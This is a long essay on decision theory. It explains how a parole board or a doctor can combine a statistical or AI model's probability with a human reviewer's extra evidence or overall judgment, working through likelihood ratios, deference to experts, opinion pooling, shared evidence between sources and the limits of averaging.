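The derivation compares people with the same inputs, but the table groups them by score. Two men can both score 20% for different reasons, one because he is young and the other because he has a long record. Grouping by score is still reasonable if the model is right about both kinds of men, because the inputs then don't help separate the violent men from the others within a band. Suppose half of the 4,000 men are young with short records, half are older with long ones, and each half has a true rate of 20%. Then each half includes 400 of the 800 violent men and 1,600 of the 3,200 others.

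The update can go wrong when the new fact predicts violent arrest better for some men than for others. Suppose three-quarters of young men get into trouble in prison, whether or not they are later arrested for a violent crime. Older men get into trouble less often, but those who do are about twice as likely as other older men to be arrested for a violent crime later.

| Men at 20% | Poor conduct, violent arrest | Poor conduct, the rest | Ratio | Probability after poor conduct |
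|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, short record | 300 of 400 | 1,200 of 1,600 | 1 | 20% |
| Older, long record | 180 of 400 | 400 of 1,600 | 1.8 | 31% |
| Both | 480 of 800 | 1,600 of 3,200 | 1.2 | 23% |

The 23% is the correct average for badly behaved men with this score, but it is too high for the young ones and too low for the older ones. Adding the threat brings the young man's probability to 33% and the older man's to 47%, so a board that looks only at the score will release an older man whose probability is above its own threshold for refusing release.

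The score is an exact substitute for the inputs when the ratio is the same for every combination of inputs that produces that score. A board can rarely check this. If its 10,000 records fall into 200 combinations of age, arrests and offence, each combination has about 50 men and five violent arrests, too few to show whether a ratio is 1.2 or 1.8. Usually the best the board can do is group records by score and look separately at any group for whom the fact clearly means something different.

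Agarwal and colleagues made a similar substitution. Nobody can record everything a radiologist notices in an image, so the researchers used the probabilities radiologists gave without AI help as a stand-in for what the radiologists had seen.

### Estimating a ratio without data

Few boards have a table like this for threats. The reviewer can instead ask someone who knows the prison well, perhaps herself, for two frequencies. Of 100 men the model put at 20% who were later arrested for violence, how many had made a verified threat? Of 100 men at 20% who had no such arrest, how many had? If the answers are 6 and 3, the ratio is 2. Both questions specify men at 20% because people asked simply whether a threat is a bad sign will compare violent men with prisoners in general, and so may count factors the model has already used.

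A third question checks the first two answers: of 100 men with a predicted probability of 20% who made a threat, how many were later arrested for a violent offense? With a ratio of 2, the answer should be 33. If she says 60, her answer implies odds of 1.5 and a ratio of 6, and she needs to reconsider all three answers.

She will rarely be sure of one number, so she should give a range. A ratio between 1.5 and 3 puts the man's probability, before any allowance for his conduct, between 27% and 43%, and the board releases him in either case. It helps to calculate the ratio at which the decision would change. The threshold is odds of 0.82 and the model's odds are 0.25, so the threat must be at least 3.3 times as common among the violent men to keep him in prison, or 2.7 times once she has allowed for his conduct. Judging whether it is more than three times as common is much easier than estimating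 the exact ratio. If her range runs from 1.5 to 5, the decision could go either way, and she has good reason to find out more about the threat before she votes.

Next, she should pull her estimate towards 1, because she may have missed some overlap between the new fact and the inputs, and overlap usually makes a fact look stronger than it is. She can do this by multiplying the logarithm of the ratio by a number between 0 and 1, where 0 means ignoring the fact and 1 means accepting the first estimate. In the conduct table, going from 2.08 to 1.2 cuts the logarithm to a quarter. The cut is heavy because the fact is closely tied to age and arrests. A threat made last week probably needs a smaller cut. Halving its logarithm turns 2 into 1.4 and puts the man at 26%. No formula gives the right amount without data, and a reviewer who cuts everything heavily will end up ignoring real evidence.

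Small numbers are another reason for caution. Suppose the reviewer remembers four men who made threats and whom the model had put at 20%, and two of them had violent arrests. Those cases alone give a probability of 50% and a likelihood ratio of 4. She can steady the estimate by adding ten imaginary men for whom the threat made no difference, so that two of the ten had a violent arrest. The total is then 4 out of 14, or 29%, and the ratio is 1.6. She chooses how many imaginary men to add, and a larger number expresses more doubt about her memory. Her memory may also be skewed, because people are more likely to remember a man who made a threat and carried it out.

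New facts can overlap with each other as well as with the model. The threat might appear in a guard's report, a psychologist's note and a letter from the man's sister. If the reviewer doubles the odds for each document, she reaches 67%. But if the psychologist and the sister both heard about the threat from the guard, the three documents are one piece of evidence, and she should double the odds only once, which gives 33%. She should therefore group facts by their original source and give each group a single ratio.

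Conduct and the threat may also overlap, although the calculation above assumed that they do not. The ratio for a second new fact should come from men who have the same score and share the first fact. Suppose that, among badly behaved men with a score of 20%, 9% of those who go on to violence have made threats, compared with 6% of the rest. The ratio is then 1.5, and the man's probability ends at 31% instead of 37.5%. If his conduct counts as poor only because the guards logged the threat as misconduct, the reviewer should drop the separate adjustment for conduct.

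A psychologist may offer a ratio of her own, for instance that men who make threats are three times as likely to be violent. The board member must then decide how much weight to give it, as factfinders in court must with a forensic expert's opinion (Lund and Iyer, 2024, *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations*). The first question is which men the psychologist compared. If she means all prisoners, her figure has the same fault as the 2.08. She may also be comparing probabilities of violence rather than how common threats are in the two groups.

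### Why defer to a model that has less evidence?

Under this rule, the reviewer starts from the model's 20% and decides only how far to move from it. She might object that the model shouldn't set the starting point, because she has read everything it used and more.

An adviser can deserve deference because she has more evidence or because she is better at assessing evidence. This distinction goes back to Ned Hall's *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (2004). Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, describes it as the difference between deferring to an adviser's information and deferring to her judgment. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, discuss a similar account, in which people and AI systems make different errors because they differ in information and capability.

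The reviewer has all three of the parole model's inputs, so any reason to defer to it comes from how it weighs them. It learned to weigh them from the outcomes of thousands of cases, more than she can remember.

Elga's terms for the two kinds of deference are "expert" and "guru". He treats his weather forecaster as an expert if he adopts her probability as it stands, so that when she gives a 60% chance of rain he believes 60% too. That makes sense only if she has all his information and uses it well. But suppose he has been secretly seeding the clouds, and she, unaware of this, gives a 5% chance of rain. He shouldn't adopt her 5%, and he shouldn't ignore it either. He should believe what she would believe if someone told her about the seeding. That is treating her as a guru:

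expert: P(H | adviser's probabilities are P′) = P′(H)

guru: P(H | adviser's probabilities are P′) = P′(H | my extra information)

With the threat as the extra information, the guru formula becomes the updating rule. The argument for the rule then has four premises:

1. Given only the inputs, the model's probability is better than the reviewer's.
2. The reviewer has relevant information that the model lacks.
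3. Someone who trusts an adviser's judgment but has extra information should believe what the adviser would believe with that information added.
4. Multiplying the model's odds by the conditional likelihood ratio gives what the model would have produced with the threat added.

The first premise depends on track records, and it won't hold for every case even if it holds on average. Elga thinks that complete deference is rarely reasonable. For example, he would conclude that his weather forecaster was crazy if she were confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow. If a model gives a 97% chance of violence for a man with one old conviction for shoplifting, the reviewer should suspect a data error before she updates on anything.

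The second premise is true of the threat, so the reviewer cannot treat the model as an expert in Elga's sense. A theorem of the statistician David Blackwell implies that regarding one's better-informed self as an expert is never a bad idea, provided that one always knows exactly what evidence one has (Weatherson 2026, *Deference and Infinite Frames*). But the theorem concerns someone who updates correctly. A reviewer who habitually treats a ratio of 1.2 as if it were 5 may do better to ignore her extra information.

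The third premise is hard to deny in the cloud-seeding case, but the analogy is weakest on the fourth. A human forecaster has views about cloud seeding, or could form some. The parole model has no entry for threats, so it has no probability conditional on one, and the reviewer must supply the ratio herself. She defers to the model because it weighs evidence better than she does, yet she has to weigh the most important new fact alone. The rule at least limits her errors to this one ratio. If it is 1.5 times too high, her final odds are 1.5 times too high. Reweighing his age, arrests and past offence as well could add an error for each.

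But she can still see the arrests, and setting them aside may feel like ignoring evidence. Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, examines this worry for a person who has formed a judgment from some evidence. Counting both the judgment and the evidence looks like double counting, but ignoring the evidence is also wrong. One solution is that the judgment "screens off" the evidence, meaning that once the person has made the judgment, the evidence makes no further difference to the conclusion. For example, fingerprints at a crime scene are evidence of guilt because they suggest that the suspect was there. If the detective already knows the suspect was there, the fingerprints add nothing to the case for guilt.

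A parole reviewer who has the three inputs can still learn from the model's 20%, because she can't work out that figure from the inputs unaided. The opposite view, that the evidence screens off the judgment, would be true of a perfect reasoner, who could work out the 20% and so would learn nothing from being told it.

Weatherson rejects the general principle that judgments screen evidence. In one of his cases, a doctor, Helen, has been on duty for 12 hours, by which point doctors tend to be too cautious. She thinks a certain dose is probably right, but given the symptoms it could also do harm, and tests could settle the matter. If her judgment screened off the symptoms, she could reason that since she favours the dose, and tired doctors tend to be too cautious, she can skip the tests. Weatherson calls this a horrible breach of good practice, because she still has evidence that the dose might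 do harm.

He also argues that the principle leads to a regress. If a judgment replaces the evidence, a second judgment based on the first should replace the first, and so on until no evidence is left. One way to stop the regress is to accept only judgments that correction would leave unchanged. He objects with the example of a baseball forecaster who knows he is slightly overconfident, so that when he estimates a probability at 20%, it should be 22%. This correction leaves only 0, 50% and 100% unchanged, and it would be absurd to allow him no other probabilities.

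These objections are weaker against a statistical model. The board can correct a score of 20% to 22% if past outcomes support it, and it doesn't correct the 22% again because it measured the error on the original scores. It can also check in its records whether the score screens off the inputs, without relying on a general principle about judgments. But Weatherson is right that evidence can matter again after someone has formed a judgment from it. In the example of the young and older men, the score screens off the inputs until the reviewer learns about the poor conduct. After that, she needs the man's age and record to decide between 20% and 31%. She should not adjust the score for his arrests, but she has to consider them when she interprets the new evidence.

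The reviewer might also want to defer fully to someone else, such as the prison psychologist, and use the same weighted average of the two figures whenever the psychologist and the model disagree. *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters* (Gallow, 2018) shows that this plan is inconsistent. A simple version of the argument assumes that both give only whole percentages. If the reviewer is right to defer to the model, then 20% of the men it puts at 20% will have a violent arrest. The combined figures for those men can average 20% only if the psychologist's figures for them also average 20%. The same holds with the roles reversed.

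If the highest figure that either ever gives is, say, 90% from the model, then the psychologist's figures for the men it rates at 90% must average 90%. None of them is higher, so all of them are 90%. The same argument applies to the next highest figure, and so on down, so the two never disagree. The reviewer must therefore give up full deference to at least one of them, or let the weights vary with the figures. Weatherson's 2026 paper constructs a case of varying weights, with infinitely many possible probabilities, in which the more extreme of two opinions gets more weight because it probably rests on more information.

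### The broken leg

Sometimes a new fact is such strong evidence that the model's probability hardly matters. In an example that the psychologist Paul Meehl made famous in the 1950s, a formula predicts that a professor will probably go to the cinema tonight, but then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. Suppose the formula gives 90%, which is odds of 9, and a newly broken leg is 1,000 times as common among people who stay at home as among those who go. The odds fall to 0.009 and the probability to less than 1%. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are so rare that its data may not contain any. A bigger sample might not help much, since it would always miss other rare events.

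The threat in the parole case is new evidence, but its likelihood ratio is only 2, so the result still depends heavily on the model's figure. To raise a man's probability of violence from 20% to 95%, a fact would have to be 76 times as common among men who go on to violence as among those who don't. Proof that he has bought a gun and arranged to meet the person he threatened might be that strong. A stroke that has left him unable to get out of bed would be about as strong as evidence that he won't be violent.

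Critics of overrides reply that reviewers see too many broken legs. An unusual fact is easy to notice, and a reviewer who already dislikes the model's answer will go looking for one. With the board's *a* at 9 and *b* at 11, releasing a man at 95% has an expected loss of 10.45 and refusing him has one of 0.45, so catching a real broken leg saves 10. For a man at 20%, refusing has an expected loss of 7.2 and releasing has one of 2.2, so each false alarm loses 5. Two false alarms therefore cancel the saving from one real case. Suppose that among 1,000 men the model puts at 20%, a reviewer finds all five who have a decisive fact against them, but also refuses 45 others for facts that only looked decisive. She saves 50 and loses 225, so the board would have done better to forbid overrides.

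The best reply is that this is an objection to how reviewers pick exceptions, and forbidding every exception would still give up the 50. A board can ask a reviewer who claims a broken leg to show that someone has verified the fact, that it isn't a stand-in for one of the model's inputs, and that it is dozens of times as common in one group as in the other. Most facts that seem decisive will fail the last test. The updating rule still counts them, but only according to their likelihood ratios. If the reviewer had given those 45 men a ratio of 1.2 for whatever she noticed, each man's probability would have moved to 23% and he would have been released.

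The board can't list every decisive fact in advance, because a broken leg is something nobody thought to include. For unlisted facts, it has only the reviewer's own estimate of the likelihood ratio. She has probably never seen such a case, so she can't count how often similar facts came before violence, but she can explain how the fact would cause or prevent a violent arrest. The explanation is obvious if the man can't get out of bed. She would struggle to give one if he "seemed cold" at his hearing, and the board should not let her treat that impression as a broken leg.

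## Combining the model's probability with a reviewer's overall probability

The updating rule needs a likelihood ratio for each new fact, and many reviewers can't give one. Suppose the parole reviewer reads the whole file and puts the chance of a violent arrest at 40%, but can't say how much of that comes from the threat, the arrests or anything else. The board needs to combine her 40% and the model's 20% into one number. Depending on what evidence the two share, the right answer could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, a range that includes the board's threshold of 45%.

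### Dividing out the shared evidence

Suppose the model and the reviewer both weigh their evidence correctly, and whatever they don't share is conditionally independent. Then

combined odds = model's odds × reviewer's odds / odds from the shared evidence alone

Multiplying the two odds counts the shared evidence twice, and the division removes one count. The base rate is always part of the shared evidence, because both the model and the reviewer start from it.

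| Shared evidence | Odds from it alone | Combined odds | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 0.11 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Base rate and earlier arrests | 0.22 | 0.75 | 43% |
| Base rate and all three inputs | 0.25 | 0.67 | 40% |

In the last row, the reviewer has all the model's evidence, so the model's odds cancel from the numerator and denominator, leaving her 40%. If the model had all of her evidence and more, her odds would cancel instead, leaving the model's 20%. The formula assumes that both weigh their evidence correctly, in which case the same facts would lead them to the same probability. It therefore doesn't cover a reviewer who only reread the model's inputs and weighed them badly.

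The board doesn't need to know the overlap exactly. The combined probability is above 45% only if the shared evidence alone would put the man below 17%. The base rate and his arrests already put him at 18%, so the board should refuse release only if the reviewer largely ignored his arrests, which few people who have read a parole file could claim to have done.

Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, defend a rule of this kind for someone who learns another person's probability but not the reasons for it. In its simplest form, the rule combines probabilities *p* and *q* into

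*pq* / (*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*))

For 20% and 40%, the simple rule gives 14%, which is lower than either. Both numbers are above the 10% base rate, so both are evidence for a violent arrest, but the rule counts them as evidence against one because it treats 50% as neutral.

The philosophers correct this with a second version of the rule. In their example, friends are planning a day at a beach in Southern California, where 80% of days are sunny. A friend who reports an 80% chance of sun tells the others nothing new. Suppose two of them consult independent forecasts and each arrives at 90%. Their odds are 9 each, and the odds from the shared 80% base rate are 4, so the combined odds are 9 × 9 / 4, or about 20, which is a 95% chance of sun.

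Easwaran and colleagues call it synergy when the combined number is higher than either of the originals, as it is here and in the 60% row of the table. The higher number can be right because each source has only part of the evidence. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) explains the rule's appeal in these terms, citing an earlier proof that, for opinions about objective chances, the rule in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own.

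Easwaran and colleagues show that when several people update on the same fact and then multiply their odds, the fact counts once for each person. If the model and two reviewers have all used the man's arrests, the arrests multiply his odds by 8 instead of 2. Including the arrests in the shared odds and dividing by those odds twice, once for each source after the first, corrects this.

The same approach can correct for a biased source. In one of their examples, a basketball fan is too optimistic about the Los Angeles Clippers. If he would say 60% without any real evidence, then hearing 60% from him shouldn't change anyone's mind. Suppose the parole reviewer is too harsh, and would say 25% for a man whose file contained no useful evidence. Her 40% then multiplies the odds by 2 instead of 6. Even if all her evidence is independent of the model's, the combined probability is only 33%.

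Knowing what the reviewer has read isn't enough to tell which factors she shares with the model. Easwaran and colleagues imagine two people who sort newly hatched chicks by sex and can't explain how they do it. One is 70% sure that a chick is male, and the other, looking at the same chick, is 90% sure. Each may be responding to a different feature. Similarly, a parole reviewer may have reacted to the dates of the arrests, while the model used only the number of arrests.

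### Averaging the two numbers

A board that doesn't want to think about overlap could average the two probabilities, which gives 30%, or average their log-odds, which gives 29%. In the formulas below, *w* is the weight on the model, between 0 and 1, and the results are for equal weights.

| Method | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pooling | probability = *w* × model's probability + (1 − *w*) × reviewer's probability | 30% |
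| Log-odds pooling | log-odds = *w* × model's log-odds + (1 − *w*) × reviewer's log-odds | 29% |
| Multiplicative pooling | odds = model's odds × reviewer's odds / base-rate odds | 60% |

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, compare these methods, the second of which they call geometric pooling, by asking what happens when a new fact arrives. Suppose the fact is twice as common among men who are later arrested for a violent crime as among men who are not, and is independent of everything else. If it arrives after pooling, the board doubles the pooled odds. The result should be the same if it arrives before pooling.

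| Method | Fact added after pooling | Both use it before pooling | Only the reviewer uses it before pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 46% | 45% | 39% |
| Log-odds | 45% | 45% | 37% |
| Multiplicative | 75% | 86% | 75% |

Log-odds pooling gives a consistent answer when both the model and the reviewer have the fact. When only the reviewer has it, averaging halves its effect on the log-odds. Multiplicative pooling correctly handles a fact only she has, but double counts one they both have. Linear pooling is slightly off when they both have the fact and further off when only she does. Dietrich and List therefore recommend log-odds pooling for people who interpret the same information differently, and multiplicative pooling for people with separate information. They set aside the cases in between, which are the ones a parole board usually faces.

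Their climate panel example shows why averaging is wrong when experts have separate information. Every expert gives a 90% chance that greenhouse gases have passed a critical level, and each has private evidence that raised the probability from a much lower starting point. Any average of these numbers is 90%, but the panel's probability should be higher because the panel as a whole has more evidence than any one member.

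Linear pooling has practical advantages. A committee can settle one event at a time, and nobody can change its probability for snow by adding hail to the agenda. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, assess the methods by both practical and epistemic goals. Dietrich and List accept linear pooling as a fair procedure but not as a way of using evidence. A parole board doesn't need to be fair to the model, so it can ignore the fairness defence.

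Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, in *Partial Information Framework*, cite a stronger result against averaging. If two different forecasts are both calibrated, no fixed weighted average that gives both some weight is the best way to combine them. (The argument against deferring fully to both a psychologist and a model rests on the same fact.) If the reviewer has all the model's evidence and more, the best combined probability is her own, and if their evidence is independent, the best combined probability lies outside the range between the two forecasts.

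An average makes more sense when two sources give noisy readings of the same thing, like repeated measurements from one instrument. If the reviewer and the model used the same facts and each made random errors in weighing them, averaging would cancel some of the errors. Satopää and colleagues think forecasters usually differ because they have different information. Their method estimates how much each forecaster knows, and how much any two share, from the way their forecasts vary together across many questions. If two forecasters each have 60% of all the information, they must share at least 20% of the total.

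They tested the method on forecasts of political events and on students' guesses of 20 people's weights from photographs. One political question, whether the rating agency Moody's would downgrade any of eight French banks, drew 1,669 predictions from 522 people. In both tests, the method outperformed standard ones that treat disagreement as noise. It doesn't require known outcomes, so a parole board could estimate overlap from a few hundred pairs of model and reviewer probabilities without waiting two years to see who is arrested. But the two probabilities could also rise and fall together because the model and the reviewer make the same mistakes, and the board couldn't detect that from the forecasts alone.

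If several reviewers have read the file, the board can ask each of them for an estimate and a guess at the average of the others' estimates, as Asa Palley and Jack Soll proposed. People base the guess mostly on what they think everyone knows, so a gap between the estimates and the guesses is a sign of private information, which a plain average underweights. In the simplest version, the board moves the average estimate away from the average guess by the size of the gap between them. If the reviewers average 40% but expect the others to average 35%, the result is 45%. This works only if the reviewers can guess what their colleagues know.

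The best-known case for averaging comes from Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch, who in 1990 compared models with managers in forecasting catalogue sales and coupon redemptions. An equal mix of the two did better than either alone, and "50% model + 50% manager" became a popular rule of thumb. It is a reasonable first guess for a company that has no record of who forecasts better. But Blattberg and Hoch did not study the probability of a single event, and their rule ignores overlap between the model's factors and the reviewer's, so it gives this man 30% whether the reviewer's 40% rests on a new threat or on his old arrests.

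### How much a second opinion adds

If two opinions overlap, the second adds less information than the first. Amin and colleagues calculate how much less for an unknown quantity with a bell-shaped distribution. For example, a doctor and an AI system might each estimate a patient's true blood pressure by averaging four readings, with two readings in common.

The model measures information by precision, which is 1 divided by the variance, so higher precision means smaller errors. Suppose general knowledge about patients has a precision of 1, and so does each reading. The doctor's average and the AI's average then each have a precision of 4. The overlap coefficient, λ, is the share of the AI's readings that the doctor already has, which here is one half.

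Amin and colleagues then split the AI's average into the doctor's average and a new part:

AI's average = λ × doctor's average + (1 − λ) × new part

precision of the new part = (1 − λ)² / (1/AI's precision − λ²/doctor's precision)

In this example, the precision of the new part is 0.25 / (0.25 − 0.0625), or 1.33. The AI's average has a precision of 4 on its own, but adds only 1.33 to what the doctor knows. Her total is 1 + 4 + 1.33, or 6.33.

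A doctor who ignores the overlap adds up all the precisions and thinks she has 9. Amin and colleagues give her actual expected squared error as

1/*T* + 2λ × AI's precision / *T*²

where *T* is the precision she claims.

| What the doctor uses | Precision | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Her own average | 5 | 0.200 |
| Both averages, ignoring the overlap | 9 claimed | 0.160 (she expects 0.111) |
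| Both averages, used correctly | 6.33 | 0.158 |
| All six distinct readings | 7 | 0.143 |

The last row is better than the one above it because an average doesn't show which readings went into it. Combining the two averages gives each shared reading twice the weight of an unshared one, and the doctor can't correct that without a list of the readings. The same goes for the parole board. Even with a perfect formula for pooling 20% and 40%, the board would have less information than if it had a list of the facts behind them.

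Ignoring the overlap makes the doctor only slightly less accurate here. She correctly gives the two averages equal weight, but her estimate moves slightly too far from what she knows about patients in general. Her error is still much smaller than it would be without the AI. But she is far too confident, which could matter more than the error if she has to decide whether to take another reading.

In 1981 Robert Winkler published a general formula for sources with correlated errors, and in 1987 Robert Clemen took up sources with overlapping data. If two sources are equally precise and their errors have a correlation of *r*, together they provide as much information as 2/(1 + *r*) independent sources. The doctor's and the AI's errors have a correlation of one half, so their averages together provide as much information as 1.33 independent sources. An unlimited number of sources whose errors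 all had that correlation with one another would provide only as much as two. A board that adds a third and a fourth reviewer to the same file may therefore gain very little.

With more overlap, a weak AI can make the doctor worse, and the balance tips at an overlap of one half. Below that, she always does better with the AI than without it, even if she ignores the overlap completely. Above it, the AI helps her only if its precision is more than

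(prior precision + doctor's precision) × (2λ − 1)

In the other direction, the AI can become so good that the doctor's double counting spoils its estimate, and it does better alone. Writing *h* for the doctor's precision and *g* for the prior precision, this happens when the AI's precision is more than

[*h* − 2λ*g* + √((*h* − 2λ*g*)² + 8λ*h*(*g* + *h*))] / 4λ

as long as λ is below ½ + *h*/(2(*g* + *h*)), which is 0.9 in this example. Above 0.9, a doctor who ignores overlap should never combine her estimate with the AI's. One of them alone always does better.

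| Overlap | Doctor alone is best | Doctor with the AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Never | AI's precision below 6.2 | Above 6.2 |
| 75% | AI's precision below 2.5 | 2.5 to 4.6 | Above 4.6 |
| 95% | AI's precision below 4 | Never | Above 4 |

The harm from a weak AI can be modest. With an overlap of 75% and an AI whose precision is 2, the doctor's error rises from 0.200 to 0.204. If she already has all the information the AI uses, it rises to 0.224. A doctor who correctly accounted for the overlap would be in the middle column in every case.

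Amin and colleagues argue that overlap won't shrink just because AI systems improve. If a better system draws more readings from the same pool, the doctor already has about the same share of them. The overlap falls if the system gets a new kind of data the doctor lacks, so they recommend training AI systems to predict what people miss.

These results don't transfer directly to the parole board. The doctor and the AI differ only in which readings they have, and each weighs its own perfectly. The parole reviewer has all three of the model's inputs, so the overlap is complete and, under the same assumptions, the model would add nothing. But the board uses the model because it weighs those inputs better than she does, and Amin and colleagues leave that advantage out. They also leave measuring overlap in real settings to future work. A board therefore can't use their regimes to find out whether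 its model makes reviewers worse.

### When nobody knows the overlap

A board can't work out how to combine the model's and the reviewer's probabilities just from knowing how reliable each source is on its own. Suppose both sources are calibrated, and each gives every man a probability of either 80% or 40%. The example uses 100 men from each of two prisons.

| Model and reviewer | Men in each prison | Violent arrests, prison A | Violent arrests, prison B |
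|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 80% | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| One says 80%, the other 40% (ten men each way) | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Both say 40% | 40 | 20 | 10 |

In each prison, 40 of the 50 men to whom the model gives 80% have a violent arrest, as do 20 of the 50 to whom it gives 40%. The reviewer's probabilities have the same record. If the board uses either source alone and predicts violence for the men at 80%, it is right about 70 of the 100 men. If it predicts violence whenever at least one source gives 80%, it is right about 60 men in prison A and 80 in prison B. If it predicts violence only when both give 80%, it is right about 80 in prison A and 60 in prison B. Each rule therefore does better than either source alone in one prison and worse in the other, and the board can't tell from the two separate records which prison it is in.

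*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that if a rule for combining calibrated sources is guaranteed to be at least as accurate as the worst of them, it must essentially always follow the same source. It can switch only when another source is completely certain, so a reviewer could still overrule the model about a man who can't get out of bed. The theorem covers yes-or-no predictions and counts every mistake equally, so it doesn't quite fit a board that regards a mistaken release as worse than a mistaken refusal.

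De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, allow one mistake to be worse than the other. They look for the strategy with the best guaranteed result, however the sources are correlated. When there are two possible states and two possible actions, as in deciding whether to release a man who may or may not be violent, that strategy is to use the best single source and ignore the others.

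In their example, a treatment is worth 30 to a patient with Covid and −20 to a patient with flu, and the two diseases are equally likely. A cough occurs in 90% of Covid patients and 50% of flu patients. Fever occurs in 50% of Covid patients and 90% of flu patients. Treating everyone with a cough gives an average payoff of 8.5, and treating everyone without a fever gives 6.5.

A doctor who assumed the symptoms were conditionally independent would treat everyone except patients with a fever and no cough. If she were right, the payoff would be 8.75, but if the symptoms were correlated in the least favourable way, it would be 7.5. She would be risking a loss of 1 to gain 0.25.

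With more than two actions, several sources can be useful again. If there is a separate flu treatment with the mirror-image payoffs, the doctor can use the cough to decide about the Covid treatment and the fever to decide about the flu treatment. This guarantees a payoff of 17, compared with 15 from using one symptom for both. A parole board that also decides how closely to supervise released men could follow the model for release and the reviewer for supervision, if the model is better at judging release and the reviewer is better at judging supervision.

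The result requires the board to know how reliable each source is on its own. De Oliveira and colleagues note that their conclusions change if the board sees only a reviewer's 40% and knows nothing about the information behind it. Preparing for the worst possible correlation is also very cautious. A board that knows the threat was made last week, after the model's data ends, knows something about the overlap and would ignore that knowledge by following the model alone.

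Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider a person who can easily ask an AI system for hundreds of predictions and compare them with her own, but doesn't know how closely the AI's predictions follow the truth. She wants to use them in a way that is certain not to make her predictions less accurate, and that improves them in at least some cases.

If she is sure that the AI is at least slightly informative and that its errors are not positively correlated with hers, such a method always exists. She first removes the part of the AI's prediction that she could have guessed from her own, then moves cautiously in the direction of what is left. With positively correlated errors, it exists only if

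largest possible covariance of the two errors < smallest possible covariance of the AI's signal with the truth × share of the variance in her signal that is error

Covariance measures how strongly two quantities vary together. If the AI's covariance with the truth is at least 0.5 and 60% of the variance in the reviewer's signal is error, the method works as long as the covariance between her errors and the AI's is below 0.3. If only 20% is error, the limit falls to 0.1, so the method allows less shared error when the reviewer is more accurate. In a simulation with an error correlation of 0.8, the cautious method beat the reviewer alone only when her signal was noisier than the AI's.

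Byun and Wilder then compared people's forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, two language models from OpenAI. The error correlation was 0.22 when predicting effect sizes in 43 social-science experiments, and 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events. The second figure may not apply to a competent reviewer, because the human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.51, while someone who always said 50% would get 0.25 on the usual scale.

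Prompts meant to make the language models less like people, for example by telling them to argue against the obvious answer, produced a negative correlation in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task. In that combination, which used the social-science experiments, the cautious method had about 6% less error than the best forecast based on people alone. On ForecastBench, the same kind of prompt cut the error correlation to 0.50, but the combined forecast was hardly better than the recalibrated human one.

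## Using a judgment that has no number

Many reviewers never state a probability. One says "I'm worried about this one", another ticks "high" on a form, and a third writes two pages that end with "serious concerns". Pooling formulas can't use any of these. The board doesn't know how worried a reviewer has to be before she says so, which facts worried her, or even whether her worry is about violence.

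Psychiatrists have had reasons other than expected violence to call a patient dangerous. According to the *Resource Document on Psychiatric Violence Risk Assessment*, American commitment laws changed from the 1960s onwards so that hospitals could hold people for being dangerous but no longer simply for needing treatment. Commitment then became a criterion for admission to many hospitals. A psychiatrist who wanted a bed for a patient therefore had a reason to call him dangerous on weaker evidence. A later reader of the file can't tell whether "dangerous" meant that the psychiatrist expected violence or wanted to get the patient treated.

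The board first needs to pick out the facts in a written opinion. If the prison psychologist mentions the man's arrests, his conduct and the threat, the board can consider each fact separately, as it would if someone else had reported it. Her judgment adds evidence only if some concern remains once the board has accounted for those facts.

### How strong the worry would have to be

The board can often decide a case without knowing how strong the worry is. As with the threat, it only needs the likelihood ratio at which its decision would change:

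break-even ratio = odds at the decision threshold / model's odds

For the man in the parole case, this ratio is 3.27. The reviewer then says whether the evidence she can't list could be that strong. Among men with a 20% probability of a violent arrest, it would have to turn up in, for example, about 33% of those who are later arrested for violence and only 10% of those who aren't. A verified threat has a ratio of 2, so her unease about the interview would have to be much stronger evidence than a verified threat, and few reviewers would claim that.

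| Model probability | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15.5 |
| 10% | 7.4 |
| 20% | 3.27 |
| 30% | 1.9 |
| 40% | 1.2 |
| 60% | 0.55 |

At 5%, only a broken leg would change the decision, but at 40% almost any real evidence would, so there the board has to find out more about the worry. The last row applies when a reviewer feels reassured about a man the model puts above the threshold. To change the decision, whatever reassures her would have to be at least 1.8 times as common among men who stay out of trouble as among men who don't.

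A reviewer may overrate her own evidence, but the board can check her claim against how often she worries, even before it knows any outcomes. Suppose 500 men each have a predicted risk of 20%, so about 100 will have a violent arrest, and she worries about 150 of the 500. For the risk among those 150 to reach 45%, they would have to include 68 of the 100. She would have to spot about two-thirds of the violent men while worrying about less than a third of all the men. If she worries about more than 222, refusing all of them can't be right under the board's rule, even if she never misses a violent man, because fewer than 45% of them would be violent.

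Facts that the board has already counted lower the break-even ratio. Once it has counted the threat and the poor conduct, the man's odds are 0.6 and the remaining break-even ratio is only 1.36. Even a modest worry could then change the decision, but only if it is based on something other than the threat and the conduct.

### What past worries were worth

A board that keeps records can measure how much a reviewer's worry adds to the model's prediction. Suppose the model gave each of 500 men a 20% chance of a violent arrest, reviewers recorded whether they were worried about each man, and the board later learned which men had such an arrest.

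| Reviewer's note | Men | Violent arrests | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 150 | 42 | 28% |
| Not worried | 350 | 58 | 17% |
| All | 500 | 100 | 20% |

Reviewers had worried about 42 of the 100 men who went on to a violent arrest, and about 108 of the 400 who did not. The likelihood ratio is 42% divided by 27%, or 1.56. A worry raises a man's probability of violent arrest from 20% to 28%, and the absence of one lowers it to 17%. With only 150 worries, the true rate of violent arrest among men who prompt a worry could be anywhere from about 21% to 35%, giving likelihood ratios from 1.1 to 2.2. A worry alone is not enough to refuse release, because even a ratio of 2.2 is well below the required 3.27.

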